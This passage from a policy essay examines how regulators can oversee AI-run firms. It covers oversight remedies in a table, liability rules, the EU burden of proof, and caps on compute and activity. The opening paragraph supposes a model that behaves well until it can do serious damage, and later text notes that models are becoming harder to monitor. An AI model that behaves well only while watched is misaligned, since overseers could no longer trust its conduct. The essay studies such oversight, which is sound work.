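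Some oversight can work even when overseers understand much less than the firm they oversee. People can judge a doctor by results without following the medicine, and an overseer can check whether an insurer paid valid claims without knowing how its agents reasoned. This works when results appear soon and somebody independent can measure them, but not when a model behaves well until it has an opportunity to do serious damage.

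According to Uuk, the European Commission's autumn questions to OpenAI and Anthropic covered reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An open letter to EU leaders in November warned that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, and asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. Compute use is a good place to start because overseers can measure it with meters and cloud records even if they cannot follow a model's reasoning.

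### Which remedies grow with the firm?

The table applies the test to the remedies covered so far. Most of the evidence comes from official records and single cases. Only the entry for auditors rests on a randomised trial, and that trial was about factories.

| Remedy | Does its supply grow with AI-driven activity? | What limits it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry fees | Yes, if they follow turnover | Money arrives before recruits do, and profit caps can reduce the fee to zero | The Commission spent €42.6m of the €58.2m in platform fees it collected for 2025 |
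| Hiring | Slowly | Pay, rigid rules and a small pool of experts | The AI Office took about 19 months to fill its lead scientific post |
| Secondments | No | Conflicts of interest and employers' willingness to lend people | KPMG used its staff's work on tax rules to sell advice |
| Data access | Yes, because agents create records as they work | Reading time, faked entries and gaps in legal powers | METR's 1,300 OpenAI transcripts could have taken one person about 65 years to read |
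| Public compute | Only if the government keeps enlarging the overseer's share | Budgets, and developers' refusal to hand over weights | AISI found that small test budgets understate what models can do |
| Shared tools | Yes, since an extra copy costs almost nothing | People to run them, and test questions that leak | Several governments and METR use AISI's Inspect |
| Private auditors | Partly, because firms pay for more audits as they grow | Few qualified testers, and auditors' dependence on clients | New rules in Gujarat cut false reports of compliance by about 80% |
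| Courts | No | Judges' time and years of appeals | The Google search case took five years to reach a final judgment |

As a firm grows, records and software are the easiest oversight resources to expand, and skilled people and judges' time are the hardest. Giving more records to the same number of officials can even lower coverage, because the records reveal more acts that need review without helping anyone review them.

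### Liability

Another way to pass the test is to reduce the number of acts an overseer has to review. Liability does this by making a firm pay for the harm it causes, which gives it a reason to check its own agents. The right to sue also gives victims a reason to use what they know, so private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them, as Polinsky and Shavell (2005) explain in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*. If wrongly rejected claims rose tenfold, up to ten times as many customers would have evidence and a motive to complain.

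The form of liability determines how much a court has to find out. Under strict liability, a firm pays for harm however careful it was, so the court needs to know only who caused the harm and how large it was. Under a fault-based rule, the court also has to decide whether the firm should have done more, which requires knowing what the precautions would have cost. If an insurer could prevent €5 million of wrongful rejections by spending €2 million on checks, either rule should give the insurer reason to spend the money. But under the fault-based rule, the court has to establish the €2 million figure from the insurer's own records.

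Strict liability also discourages growth that isn't worth its risks, since a firm must pay for each additional harmful act. Under a fault-based rule, a firm that meets the required standard of care pays no damages, however many agents it runs.

Both rules fail if too few victims sue. If only 30% of the insurer's customers claimed their losses, it would pay €1.5 million, so skipping the checks would save it money. Group lawsuits or damages large enough to make up for the customers who do not sue would help.

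Victims can't sue an attacker they can't identify, and Hugging Face couldn't identify its attacker at first. Polinsky and Shavell see a stronger case for public enforcement when violators are hard to identify. Offering a reward to anyone who identifies a violator can lead too many people to duplicate the same search, and a private investigator may not earn enough to justify building a costly database that would benefit everyone. A public register linking agents to the companies that run them would be such a database.

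Liability is also a weak deterrent to catastrophes, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. If a laboratory with €1 billion in assets creates a 1% yearly risk of €100 billion in damage, the expected harm is €1 billion a year. The laboratory's own expected loss is only €10 million a year, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance would raise that amount, though perhaps not by enough for a disaster of that size.

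The EU has no general liability law for AI. The Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, and Voss complained the following autumn that the subject had been neglected. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that other members of the European Parliament have proposed adding liability provisions to the AI Act to fill gaps.

### The burden of proof

A victim may know who caused the harm and still lose in court because the firm has all the evidence. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, addresses part of this problem. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a product was defective if the company does not disclose relevant evidence when ordered to. A court can make a similar presumption if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows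 that a defect is likely. The directive covers harm such as injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a customer whose only loss was a rejected insurance claim.

A regulator could use the same idea by requiring an AI-run firm to keep a complete record of each important decision and treating a decision without one as non-compliant. A firm that made ten times as many decisions would then have ten times as much record-keeping to do, while the regulator could go on checking a sample. If the rule also halved the time each review took, the overseer in the earlier example could double its coverage to 2.5%, and the fine needed to deter the €1 million breach would fall from €79 million to about €40 million.

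This approach suits permits and compensation better than punishment. EU courts apply the presumption of innocence to heavy competition fines, so they would probably be wary of a large AI fine based only on a missing file. The approach could also encourage firms to produce a lot of harmless paperwork. The overseer should therefore specify a few records that it will use, such as the agent's instructions, its original log and the name of the person responsible.

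### Limits on pace

Governments can also slow the growth of the activity itself, as they do for new models when they require approval before release. Barnett considers a stronger measure, in which states ban training above a certain amount of compute and monitor large groups of AI chips to enforce the ban. Most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which makes monitoring feasible for now.

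Better training methods would gradually undermine a fixed limit on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. After two years, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train might take 1.1 × 10²⁵ at the slow rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the fast one. The limit would have to fall as the compute requirement fell, and states might also need to restrict the research behind these improvements. A state that acted alone could fall behind its rivals, so the arrangement would need international verification.

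A training limit also does little to limit the number of agents a firm runs. Training a leading model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a copy of it can run on a handful. An overseer worried about volume would need to limit the activity directly, for example by requiring that a minimum share of the firm's acts of a given type be reviewed. If that share were 10% and the overseer could complete 1,260 reviews, the firm could perform at most 12,600 such acts. It could expand further only by paying for more reviews.

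Such a rule would give the firm a reason to want a well-staffed overseer, whereas a firm that only pays a fee usually benefits from a smaller one. It would also tempt both the firm and the overseer to accept quick, superficial reviews, so a second team would have to repeat some of them.

The Federal Reserve has used a limit of this type. After Wells Fargo staff opened accounts without customers' permission, the Fed barred the bank in February 2018 from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its controls. The cap lasted until June 2025. Capping everything an AI-run firm does would be very expensive, but an overseer could limit only its most dangerous work, such as hacking tests or agents' access to payment systems, and let routine office work grow.
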